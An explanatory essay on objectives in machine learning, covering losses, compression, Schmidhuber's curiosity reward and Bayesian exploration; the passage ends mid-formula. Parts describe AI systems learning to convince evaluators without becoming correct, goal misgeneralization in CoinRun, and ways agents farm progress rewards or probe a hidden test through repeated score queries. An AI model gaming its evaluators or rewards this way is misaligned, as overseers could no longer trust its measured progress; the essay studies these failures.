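# Do learning algorithms need an intrinsic objective? Curiosity, compression and learning without a goal

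## What is a learning objective, and why would anyone do without one?

An objective function assigns a number to each state of a learning system, and learning should raise or lower that number. Almost every machine-learning method in use has one. A program that recognises faces lowers its count of mistakes, and a language model lowers a penalty for bad guesses about the next word. Methods that work on unlabelled data have objectives too. Cisneros (2022) points out in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* that k-means, a standard way of sorting data points into groups, minimises the sum of squared distances between the points and the centres of their groups. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) write most of the field as one formula, which adds a term for how badly the model does on its experience to a term that favours simpler or more robust solutions.

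People choose a learning algorithm's objective, usually with a particular task in mind. Some researchers doubt that this will ever produce a general learner, one that could pick up almost any skill. Some of them would give the learner a broad goal of its own, such as curiosity, while others would give it no goal at all.

### Losses and rewards

Suppose a program has to guess what a kilo of apples costs. It holds one adjustable number, *w*, which is its parameter, and it has seen one receipt, for 3 euros. A loss is an objective function that learning should lower. Let the loss here be half the squared error, L(w) = ½(w − 3)². Gradient descent, the usual way of lowering a loss, takes the slope of the loss at the current *w* and moves *w* a little way downhill:

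w_new = w − η × slope = w − η(w − 3)

η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5 and a first guess of 0, the guesses are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and the loss falls from 4.5 to 1.125 to about 0.28. Training a large neural network works the same way, but with billions of parameters, so the slope becomes a list with one entry per parameter, called the gradient.

Too large a step spoils this. With η = 2.5 the guesses run 0, 7.5, −3.75, and the loss goes up every time. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give the general condition: on a bowl-shaped loss with curvature S, gradient descent overshoots by more and more once S exceeds 2/η. (The apple loss has S = 1, and 2/2.5 is 0.8.)

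Other learners act as well as guess. An agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent so that its expected total reward goes up. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a video game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. Most methods also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after *t* steps by γ to the power *t*. With γ = 0.99, a coin 50 steps away counts for about 6.

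Those 10 points are an extrinsic reward, which comes from outside the learner for success at a task. The designer has to translate "abstract goals into concrete, quantifiable rewards", as the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it. An intrinsic reward comes from the learner's own state, such as a bonus whenever the next screen of the game differs from what the agent predicted. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the computation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime. Intrinsic rewards are attractive because one formula could work in many environments. Belikov also notes that nobody writes a reward function for organisms in nature. Designers often train agents on a weighted sum of extrinsic and intrinsic rewards.

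Intrinsic and extrinsic objectives differ in what goes into the formula, but a person may well have written the formula in both cases. *Learning Beyond Optimization* (Ran, 2026) therefore describes the objective in intrinsic methods as "reformulated rather than eliminated".

### Why predicting well and compressing well are the same task

The most common broad goals are prediction and compression, which are nearly the same. A formula from information theory links them. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an event to which the sender assigns probability *p*, so an event with *p* = 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with *p* = 1/8 takes 3.

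Take a weather station that reports one word a day:

| Weather | Probability | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The average report takes 1.75 bits. With no information about the climate, a station would give each word probability 1/4 and use 2 bits every day. If it reversed the true probabilities (snow 1/2, rain 1/4, the other two 1/8 each), it would use an average of 2.625. Better prediction makes reports shorter on average, but no code can average less than 1.75 bits here, because that is the entropy of the weather, the average length when the predicted probabilities are exactly right.

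The probabilities multiply over a longer message, so the bits add. Arithmetic coding uses this to compress messages. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, cuts it into pieces as wide as the predicted probabilities, keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, and cuts that piece again for the next symbol. Sun followed by snow leaves a piece 1/16 wide, and 4 bits are enough to identify it. A receiver who runs the same predictor can retrace the cuts and recover the message.

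Language-model training fits this exactly. The standard training loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the words that came next. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) observe in *Language Modeling is Compression* that this sum is the length of the compressed text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) uses the same quantity to rank language models. In the 2023 experiments, Chinchilla 70B shrank pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, even though it was trained mainly on text. The 43.4% leaves out the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but with the model's parameters added to the file, the result was about 14 times larger than the original.

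A recent result further qualifies the claim that prediction is compression. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that any efficient next-word predictor yields a compressor whose average excess over the ideal length is at most 2 bits larger than the predictor's own excess loss. To prove the converse, that a compressor yields a predictor, they had to assume that the compressor is monotone, meaning that it keeps messages in alphabetical order when it encodes them. Without that assumption the converse fails if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, on which most of cryptography relies). For example, suppose a file consists of a long random-looking string followed by the short seed from which a cryptographic generator produced it. A compressor can discard the string and keep the seed, but a predictor that reads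 from left to right reaches the string before the seed and can do no better than chance on it.

A learner that predicts better can always compress better. The reverse isn't always true, though it holds for compressors built on arithmetic coding, which is monotone.

### Four things that people call the objective

Arguments about whether a learner "has an objective" often go wrong because the word covers at least four things:

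- The designer's purpose is what the people who build the learner want from it, such as a player that finds coins.
- The written loss or reward is the formula in the training code, such as 10 for touching the coin and 0 otherwise.
- A potential is a quantity that the updates in fact always move in one direction, whether or not anyone wrote it down.
- The learned goal is what the trained system in fact pursues.

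These can all differ, and the familiar gap is between purpose and written reward. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make their answers correct more often. Training raised the evaluators' approval, which was a poor measure of correctness.

CoinRun shows a different gap, between the reward and what the agent learned to pursue. The designers wanted the agent to collect coins, and the reward was for collecting coins. But Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it afterwards, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running right and fetching the coin had earned identical rewards in training, and running right appears to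 have been easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agent might also have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall" as the learned goal.

Maier and colleagues give general reasons to expect such gaps. The model may not be able to represent the best solution, the training data are a finite sample of the world, and the optimiser stops short of the best parameters the data allow. Each of these leaves a gap between the trained system and its written objective, however well the designer chose that objective.

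The potential is the least familiar of the four, and it matters a good deal once someone claims to have no objective. Even ordinary gradient descent does not simply lower its written loss. Cohen and colleagues studied networks whose training took full passes over the data, with no randomness in the steps. The curvature of the loss tended to rise until it reached the threshold of 2/η. The parameters then began to bounce from side to side and the loss went up. The apple example would diverge at this point. The networks did not, because in a network the bouncing itself pushes the curvature back down. The loss therefore fell over the long run while jumping about in the short run. Cohen and colleagues averaged out the bounces to get a smooth path and showed that the loss along that path never rises, so it is a potential in the sense above. (Their derivation of the path is informal, though it matched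 real training runs closely.)

A hidden objective, or potential, is a hypothesis about a process, and an earlier candidate shows how easily it can be wrong. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated that gradient descent, because it moves in finite steps, follows the written loss plus a small extra term, η/4 times the squared length of the gradient. This term steers training toward gentler slopes, and in their experiments it was associated with better accuracy on new data. But Cohen and colleagues found that the correction helps only slightly while training is stable and fails once the bouncing starts, which is where much of the training of real networks takes place.

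### Rocki's two sentences

In *Towards Machine Intelligence* (2016), Kamil Rocki, then at IBM Research, listed the ingredients that a single general-purpose learning algorithm might need, drawing partly on what neuroscientists know about the cortex. He called one ingredient "Objectiveless", and his paragraph on it contains both the case against objectives and the difficulty with that case.

The paragraph begins with the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but gives correct Chinese answers by following a rule book. Rocki concludes that a better score on a task need not mean a better understanding of it. This does no harm when only the score matters, but a general learner should acquire concepts that it can carry over to new tasks. Rocki then hypothesizes that following the gradient of an objective may keep a learner from discovering unknown parts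 of the space it searches, that progress in learning is not the same as closeness to the objective, and that having an objective "is the problem itself". For the last of these, Rocki cites *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 book by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. The next sentence begins, "Clearly, the learning algorithm should have a goal". Rocki adds that this goal may be very broad and gives Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity and creativity as an example.

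The two sentences may be consistent if "objective" means a task set from outside and "goal" means something broad and internal. The rest of the paper supports this reading. Rocki lists compression and prediction among the ingredients, and writes that the best a learner with no task can do is observe and learn to predict.

The arguments against task-specific objectives also apply to prediction objectives. Both have gradients, and if following gradients closes off unexplored territory, it matters little whether the gradient comes from a count of misclassified photographs or a measure of surprise. The Chinese Room argument applies to both as well, since someone who thinks that answering correctly falls short of understanding has no obvious reason to think that predicting correctly comes any closer. Rocki simply equates the ability to predict with understanding. The paper is a review and tests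 none of this, so the two sentences are best read as pointers to two research programmes that oppose the same approach.

Schmidhuber's programme keeps the objective but changes what it measures. Belikov credits Schmidhuber with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity. The best-known version rewards an agent for compression progress, the bits it saves when it improves its model of what it has already seen. In a newer, related proposal, *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) argues that an agent should produce its own objectives from its internal state as it goes along. Gershman still holds that learning requires an objective, because improving performance on one is what distinguishes learning from other changes over time, such as the wear in a robot's joints.

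Stanley and Lehman's programme drops the objective, most famously in novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Cisneros gives two reasons to do this. First, a broad purpose is very hard to write down. A walking robot should not fall over, but how it stays up depends on the terrain and on whether a leg is damaged, and a substitute such as "head not touching the ground" misses many ways of failing. Second, objectives can be deceptive, so that improving the score leads the search away from the solution. Cisneros therefore reserves the word "unsupervised" for learning with no predefined objective, a definition that would exclude K-means and every language model.

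If Gershman's definition holds, learning without any objective is a contradiction in terms. Cisneros rules out only an objective that someone fixed beforehand, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Learning without a loss still has a practical problem, however we define an objective. A loss reduces every kind of failure to one number. Ran, who wants to do without one, concedes that a system then can't determine from its results alone whether it has searched too little or has a design that could never work.

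## How does a reward for compression progress work?

Schmidhuber developed the reward for compression progress over about twenty years, through several designs for curious agents. Each design had a flaw, and these flaws explain most of the final formula.

### From surprise to progress

The first design, from 1990, had two neural networks. A world model predicted the agent's next input from its earlier inputs and actions, and a controller chose the actions. Part of the controller's reward was proportional to the world model's error. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the intended cycle. The controller seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. The model learns from them, so its error falls, and so does the reward. The controller then gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and moves on.

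The cycle stalls wherever the error can't fall. If an agent rewarded for prediction error watches a television that shows only static, its error stays high however long it trains, so it keeps earning reward and keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. An orderly process that is too complicated for the model to learn has the same effect. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, admits that the first design optimistically took a large error to mean room for improvement.

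The 1991 paper therefore proposes rewarding learning progress, the change in the error. An extra network learns how large the world model's error tends to be in each situation, and the controller's reward depends on how much this estimate improves after each observation. When the agent watches static, the estimate soon settles at a high value, so the reward stops. In a second version, a network learns to predict how the next learning step will change the world model's output, and the reward is the absolute value of that prediction. Static pushes the output up one moment and down the next, so the expected change is close to zero. Schmidhuber reports a test in a world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to 10 times faster than with random exploration, because the curious agent soon concentrated on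 the states where the model could still improve.

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, replaced prediction error with information gain. Their agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the frequencies as estimated probabilities. Its reward is how far the latest observation moves those estimates. After ten trials of an action, one more result can shift an estimate by about a tenth at most, and after a thousand trials by about a thousandth. The agent therefore earns some reward for visiting a random process while it learns the probabilities, but the reward fades as the count grows.

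In the larger of two test worlds, 99 of the 100 states responded to every action in a fixed way, while in the last state every action led to a random state. Nearly everything there was to learn lay in that noisy state, and the curious agent learned to go straight there. It took 26 million steps to capture 459.0 of the world's 460.5 units of entropy, compared with 1.6 billion for random exploration. In the smaller world, random exploration was ahead for the first 8,000 steps or so, while the curious agent was still finding out where it could learn anything.

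Counting single events misses any regularity that only a program can express. For example, the digits of π look random to a statistical learner that sees a limited stretch of them, but a short program computes them all. Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber tried a more powerful design in which two modules proposed programs, bet on the results and won reward from each other. The general theory that followed uses a compressor of the agent's whole history, because a compressor can in principle exploit any regularity.

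### The parts and the formula

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives the agent four parts. The first is a stored history of everything the agent has sensed and done. The second is a compressor, such as a predictive neural network, that is continually improved to encode the history in fewer bits. The third measures each improvement in compression, and the fourth is a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that chooses the actions expected to lead to further improvements. Schmidhuber thinks storing the whole history is less extravagant than it sounds. He estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of input at 100,000 bits per second, about the rate needed for a film of reasonable resolution.

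The reward for the step from *t* to *t* + 1 is the number of bits that the improvement saves:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is the history including the newest observation, p(t) is the old compressor and p(t+1) is the improved one. C is the number of bits a compressor needs to encode the history, and it must include the description of the compressor itself. Otherwise the agent could copy the whole history into its compressor and report a length of zero. Both compressors encode the same history, so an observation that is hard to encode lengthens both terms and doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

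Suppose that an agent watches a light and has recorded 100 readings of "on" or "off". It starts with no model and stores each reading as 1 bit. (The program lengths below are invented for the example.)

If the light is always off, a 10-bit program meaning "always off" replaces the 100 bits, and the agent gets a reward of 90, one for each bit saved. When the next 100 readings are also off, the compressor already predicts them, so the agent gets no further reward.

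If the light repeats off, off, on, on, the agent may first discover that every second reading repeats the one before it. Suppose this rule takes 15 bits. The other 50 readings still take 1 bit each, so the total is 65 bits and the agent earns a reward of 35. If it then discovers that the pairs alternate, a 25-bit program reproduces all the readings and the agent earns another 40.

If a coin flip sets the light each time, the readings have no pattern to learn. Suppose 53 of the 100 readings happen to be "on". A model that assigns "on" a probability of 53% saves about a quarter of a bit over the whole record but takes several bits to write down, so adopting it would give a negative reward.

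| Light | Code length in bits | Reward for progress | Surprise in the next 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 100, then 10 | 90 | 0 bits |
| Off, off, on, on | 100, then 65, then 25 | 35, then 40 | 0 bits |
| Coin flips | 100 | 0 | 100 bits |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep receiving the reward in the last column for as long as it watched the coin.

An agent stops making progress on anything it has already learned, so the controller has to learn where new progress is likely. Schmidhuber's example in the 2010 paper is a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds a noise generator. The best policy is to open the next unopened red box, and an agent can learn this policy even though each red box gives a reward only once.

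Computing the full formula takes longer as the agent ages, because it requires encoding the agent's whole history. The systems Schmidhuber had built by 2010 used only parts of the history, and he warns that scoring a system on recent data alone can miss a decline in its performance on older data.

Ngo, Schmidhuber and Ring (2011), in *Compression Progress-Based Curiosity Drive for Developmental Learning*, built a small agent whose reward is an approximate count of saved bits. At each step it chose one of four functions to practise, each with its own small neural network. One function always gave 1, one copied the first of two input bits, one was XOR (1 if the two bits differ), and one was the output of a pseudo-random number generator. The agent practised the constant for about 100 steps and then mostly the copying function until about step 1,500. The XOR network, which had made no progress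 until then, suddenly began to improve, and the agent switched to it. It never settled on the pseudo-random function. What counts as noise depends on the learner. A short program produces the pseudo-random output, so it isn't strictly noise, but these networks couldn't find that program.

Schmidhuber also offers the formula as an explanation of art, music, science and jokes. On this account, a melody is interesting while the listener is still picking up its regularities, and dull once it is familiar or if it never begins to make sense. The evidence is anecdotal, such as the grin Schmidhuber saw in the mirror whenever his juggling improved. The 2008 paper proposes experiments to test whether people report enjoying a sequence most when their predictions are improving fastest.

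### Rewards that add up

An agent that ignores noise might still find some way to collect rewards for progress without getting any better. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, describe a setting in which it can't. Their agent earns the fall in its loss on a test set that never changes, and that the agent can neither see nor influence. If E₀ is the loss at the start and E₁, E₂ and so on are the losses after each update, the reward for update *t* is E₍t−1₎ − E₍t₎. Over *T* updates the rewards add up like this:

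(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E₍T−1₎ − E₍T₎) = E₀ − E₍T₎

The total reward always equals the model's net improvement on the test, because the intermediate losses cancel. A model whose loss falls from 8 bits to 6 and then to 5 earns rewards of 2 and 1, for a total of 3. If the loss instead falls to 6, rises to 7 and then falls to 5, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2, which still add up to 3. The total reward is limited because the loss can't fall below some minimum.

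The same argument solves the noisy TV problem. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, so no model can encode its flips in fewer bits on average. A model that initially expects heads 90% of the time needs about 1.74 bits per flip. It can earn a total reward of 0.74 by learning that the coin is fair, after which no further reward is possible.

A real test set is only a sample, so the measured loss will differ from the true loss. If Δ is the largest such error over all the models that the agent could reach, the measured loss is at most E₀ + Δ at the start and at least E₍T₎ − Δ at the end. The total reward therefore exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many updates the agent makes, because the intermediate losses cancel. Mittal and Gupta wrote these proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

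The size of Δ depends on the test set and the learner. For 1,000 possible models, 512 test examples and losses between 0 and 4.6, the standard bound puts Δ at about 0.47 with 95% confidence. Δ shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and the experiments came close to that rate. But a large neural network can reach far more than 1,000 models, and the bound is useless for one that can memorise the test set. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test set of 24 examples, it appeared to improve by 2.39 but got worse by 1.50 on fresh examples.

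### How agents can still farm the reward

Clipping negative rewards to zero removes the penalty for setbacks, so the terms no longer cancel. A model that alternates between 5 and 6 bits earns 1 every time it returns to 5, indefinitely, with no lasting improvement. In Mittal and Gupta's test, the clipped rewards added up to 1.417 even though the model got worse by 0.072. Ngo and colleagues also clipped their rewards, but they compared each new network with the best one so far. On the same data, a network that forgets something and relearns it then earns nothing the second time.

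The cancellation also requires every reward to refer to the same loss. If the test measures one skill but the agent is scored on whatever it is practising, the agent can practise a second skill and let the first decay, earning a reward at every step while its test result gets worse. Mittal and Gupta found that progress measured on data the agent chose was between 29 and 30, while progress on the hidden test was only about 0.73, a fortyfold exaggeration. When they biased the agent's data as far as the experiment allowed, performance on the hidden test fell slightly.

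Schmidhuber's formula falls between these cases. The agent chooses what goes into its history, but the compressor has to encode all of it, so forgetting counts against the agent. The rewards don't cancel completely, because a new observation lengthens the history between one reward and the next. Apart from the length of the initial compressor, they add up to

total reward = bits that each observation cost on arrival − bits that the whole history costs now

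In the blinking light example, the total is 100 − 25 = 75 bits, the same as 35 + 40. The agent can increase the total by compressing its history better, or by finding more data that take many bits to encode at first and fewer later. A second light with a different rhythm might add another 75 bits, and so might a thousandth, even if none of them helps with anything else. An agent could even manufacture such data by scrambling a file and later revealing the key to itself. Schmidhuber wants a curious agent to have an endless supply of things to learn, but this means a large total doesn't show that the agent has become better at anything in particular.

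Every reward reveals a little about the test, so even a fixed test does not stay completely hidden. Mittal and Gupta let an attacker make 8,000 queries to a test of 200 examples and see only the scores. The attacker's measured progress exceeded its progress on fresh examples by 3.24, about twice the 2Δ limit of 1.64, in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores removed the gap, and using tests with at least 3,200 examples kept it below the limit.

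### A small advantage in practice

Mittal and Gupta also tested whether this reward helps a learner choose what to practise. A network learned to transform coloured grids, in the style of the ARC reasoning puzzles. Of the 32 puzzle sources, 24 had a rule to learn and 8 produced noise. A scheduler chose the source for each round of practice. The researchers compared different rewards for the same scheduler, and also tested uniform sampling and a version given the identities of the noise sources. Two of the rewards were well-known curiosity bonuses. Random network distillation (RND) rewards inputs on which one network can't yet match the output of a fixed, random network. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards errors in predicting the features of the input that are relevant to the agent's actions.

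| What guided practice | Accuracy | Share of practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of which sources were noise | 0.391 | 0% |
| Progress on the hidden test | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

The reward for prediction error made the scheduler spend half its practice on noise, as the noisy TV problem would suggest. Progress on the hidden test was the best reward, but it beat uniform sampling by only 0.011, with a standard deviation of about 0.005 across runs in each condition. There was little room for improvement, since even perfect knowledge of the noisy sources improved on uniform sampling by only 0.015.

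Mittal and Gupta concede that the lead in accuracy is narrow and base their argument on the time spent on noise. That argument is weak too, since ICM spent less time on noise, and the hidden-test reward reduced it by only 3 percentage points compared with uniform sampling. The hidden-test reward may also have had an advantage, because it was computed on held-out examples like those used to measure final accuracy, while the curiosity bonuses used the learner's own stream of data. The experiment shows that rewarding raw error can be worse than choosing at random. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because the scheduler only chose among 32 known sources.

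### Is a fixed test still an intrinsic reward?

Belikov's condition is that an intrinsic reward may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, so a reward computed from a test that the agent can't see doesn't qualify. Schmidhuber's definition in the 2010 paper is looser and requires only that the reward be independent of external reward. The reward's origin doesn't matter. Human curiosity evolved because it helped people survive, but Schmidhuber counts it as intrinsic because it now works independently of that purpose.

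In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) thinks it is hard to formally distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward. In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a "critic" in the agent's environment, which makes every reward look extrinsic. But Barto notes that the "agent" in the diagram corresponds only to the part of an animal that learns from reward, and the critic is outside that part but still inside the animal's nervous system. By the same reasoning, Mittal and Gupta's hidden test could be inside a robot but outside the part of it that learns.

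E₀ is fixed before the agent does anything, so an agent that maximises E₀ − E₍T₎ is minimising E₍T₎, its final loss on a test that someone else chose. This is an ordinary objective, except that the agent receives the reward in steps. The agent may still decide what to practise on, but the property that protects the reward from farming also removes most of the difference from conventional training. Schmidhuber's reward is more intrinsic to the learner because the agent's actions determine the data on which it is scored, but for the same reason Mittal and Gupta's guarantee cannot apply to it.

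### Judging interest before the effort

All these rewards arrive after the learning. An agent with two books and time for only one needs to know beforehand which will teach it more. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore argue that interest should be a forecast. In their *Position* conference slides, they define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from engaging further with something.

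An agent could train a second model to make the forecast, much as the 1991 agent did. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons this may be difficult. What is interesting changes as the agent learns, a single training example may require a whole round of learning, and it is hard to tell which of many data points produced an improvement. They instead ask how much an agent can infer from the course of its past progress.

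The agent's compressed experience, with the new object added at the end, forms a string of data. The length of the shortest program that prints this string depends on how many steps the program is allowed. With very few steps, the program can do little more than contain a copy of the string. As the limit rises, shorter programs can finish in time, and the minimum length falls in a series of drops, or breakthroughs. A drop can come from a regularity within the object or from a connection between the object and something the agent already knew. The agent has tracked the minimum length up to some limit and is trying to determine whether it will drop again.

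The answer comes from counting strings. Suppose that the shortest program for a string has *k* bits, of which *m* describe its structure and the other *k* − *m* fill in patternless detail. There are then about 2^(k−m) strings with the same history of drops, one for each way of filling in the detail. The number *m* also marks where the last drop occurs. Say that the agent saw the last drop at 20 and has searched up to 30 without another. Strings with no more drops to come number about 2^(k−20). Strings with another drop ahead must have at least 30 bits of structure, so there are only about 2^(k−30) of them. The chance of another breakthrough is about 1 in 1,000, and each further unit of stagnation halves it. (The theorem is looser than this example, because it allows an error factor that can grow as a power of the string's length.)

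This calculation assumes that all strings of the same length are equally likely, an assumption Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the Length Prior. Under that prior, a late breakthrough is also small, saving 2 bits on average, because each extra bit of compression halves the number of strings that allow it.

The Algorithmic Prior gives a string the probability that a randomly typed program would print it, which favours strings with short programs. This offsets the rarity of highly compressible strings, so a large saving is as likely as a small one. Suppose the best program so far has 1,000 bits and the search has reached 200 bits. If the length can drop again, the final length will average 600 bits, a saving of 400. A drop is also about 800 times more likely than under the Length Prior, so the expected progress is about 160,000 times greater. Expected progress still shrinks exponentially as the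 stagnation continues.

The Speed Prior penalises long running times as well as long programs. Further compression progress is very unlikely under this prior, because a string with high probability has a fast, short program that the search would already have found.

Hope would fade exponentially along this scale, but far more slowly in clock time. To convert a position on the scale into a running time, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. The function grows faster than any computable one, so one more unit of stagnation can mean more steps than any computer could ever take.

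To find out whether the pattern holds at feasible running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. They ran about 120 million 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and append others at the end; 34 million starting patterns for Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton; and 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. For each output that several programs produced, they traced how the shortest program shrank as they allowed more steps. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less progress remained on average. Expected progress was again higher under the Algorithmic Prior than under the Length Prior. Under the Speed Prior, it was higher than in theory, especially in Rule 110, where no program finishes very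 quickly.

These tests traced the best program that exists at each running time, without involving a learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learning system stays near that limit. The forecast also depends on the prior, a guess about what sort of data the world contains. In their theory, the number and size of past breakthroughs hardly matter, although existing curious agents often rely on the size of recent progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that this holds everywhere. Weather and living things seem to offer new regularities at every level of detail, so a long record of discoveries ought to be a sign of more to come, even after a pause. Nobody has yet defined a prior that captures this.

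A learner guided only by recent progress would also give up on anything that takes long preparation. For about 1,500 steps, Ngo and colleagues' agent had no more reason to practise XOR than to practise the pseudo-random function. It kept trying XOR only because its designers made it occasionally pick a function at random.

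## In theory, does an agent that already has a goal also need curiosity?

Schmidhuber's curious agents don't need a task. Most reinforcement-learning agents have one, and their designers often add a curiosity bonus so that the agents explore enough to succeed at it. But exploring helps with almost any goal, so an agent that planned well enough might explore without the bonus.

### Why an ideal planner explores anyway

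Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. Machine A always pays 60 cents. Machine B is new, and the agent believes there is a 30% chance that it always pays 1 euro and a 70% chance that it never pays. A pull of B is worth 30 cents on average, so an agent with one pull left should choose A.

Pulling A ten times earns 6 euros. If the agent instead tries B once and goes back to A when B pays nothing, it has a 30% chance of earning 10 euros and a 70% chance of earning 5.40, for an average of 6.78. The trial costs 30 cents in expected winnings but adds an expected 12 cents (a 30% chance of an extra 40) to each later pull, so it raises expected winnings overall if the agent has at least four pulls in total.

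This agent maximises only its expected winnings, so information is valuable to it only for the extra reward it makes possible. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the value of perfect information about an action as the expected gain from learning the action's true value. Here, that gain is 12 cents per pull. If B turns out to be worthless, the gain is zero, because the agent would have played A anyway. Watching static also has zero value, because nothing on the screen could change a decision. An ideal planner therefore has no noisy TV problem. It would also ignore a pattern that it could learn but never use, unlike an agent rewarded for compression progress.

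The same reasoning applies to any environment. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each way the world might be, and updates these probabilities as it observes. For each action it considers, it works out what each possible result would teach it and how it would act afterwards. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over all these futures. It explores exactly as much as the prior and the reward justify, without a separate term for curiosity.

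*Knowledge is reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) turns this into a training method. The agent immediately receives credit for all the future reward it can predict from what it now knows, so in the example it would be credited for the later euros as soon as B first paid out. Without any heuristic bonus, agents trained this way learned difficult information-gathering tasks on which standard algorithms failed. Like a curiosity reward, the credit arrives when the agent learns something, but its size depends entirely on the task.

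An agent can also learn to explore from reward alone. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, fine-tuned a small language model to choose among three slot machines. New machines replaced the old ones every 30 rounds on average. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect knowledge, the model scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a classic method that acts on a guess about the machines drawn at random from its beliefs, scored 0.61. When the machines changed every round on average, the model's score fell to 0.04, and with a memory of only 32 tokens it fell to −0.05. In both cases the agent could no longer use what it had learned in earlier rounds, so exploring did not help it.

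One result doesn't fit this account. Rentschler and Roberts trained the model to ignore all rewards after the current round, so giving up reward for information no longer served its objective, yet it explored the slot machines about as well as before. They attribute this to the network's choices, which are almost random when there is little evidence and become more consistent as evidence accumulates. But in a small maze, where finding the goal takes several moves, the same change cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41. The training data in both tasks came from an agent that acted at random. Random actions find rewards often enough in worlds this small, but they soon fail in larger ones.

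### Twenty correct choices in a row

*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) notes that computing the exact Bayes-optimal policy is intractable even when the world has very few states, because the agent has to plan over its possible future beliefs as well as over states. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, each step can turn out in 40 ways (4 actions times 10 next states), so looking ten steps ahead means considering about 10 million billion futures. In practice, agents need shortcuts, and the usual one is to act at random some of the time.

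Suppose a door opens only after an agent makes 20 correct choices in a row, each between left and right. A wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. Random choices succeed once in 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about once in a million. Every reward is zero until the door opens, so the agent can't learn anything from its rewards before then.

Now suppose the agent gets a bonus for any choice it hasn't yet tried, remembers where each choice led, and plans its route to collect more bonuses. If left fails at the first position, the agent goes right next time and reaches the second position, where it again has two untried choices. Each failed attempt rules out one of the 20 wrong choices, so the agent opens the door by the 21st attempt at the latest. With 40 positions it would need at most 41 attempts, compared with about a trillion for random play. The agent needs the planning as well as the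 bonus, because if it considered only the bonus for its next choice, it would run out of untried choices at the first position and have no reason to return to the fifteenth.

When results depend partly on chance, one try isn't enough, so the bonus should shrink gradually. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, calls the principle "Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty". The agent treats a poorly known option as if it were good, and then either the option is good or the agent learns that it isn't. Kolter and Ng's version, from 2009, adds β/(1 + n) to the reward for an action, where n is roughly the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. With β = 2H², and provided that the agent stops revising its estimates after enough tries, its expected reward over the next H steps is within ε of the ideal Bayesian agent's on all but about

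S × A × H⁶ / ε² × log(S × A / δ)

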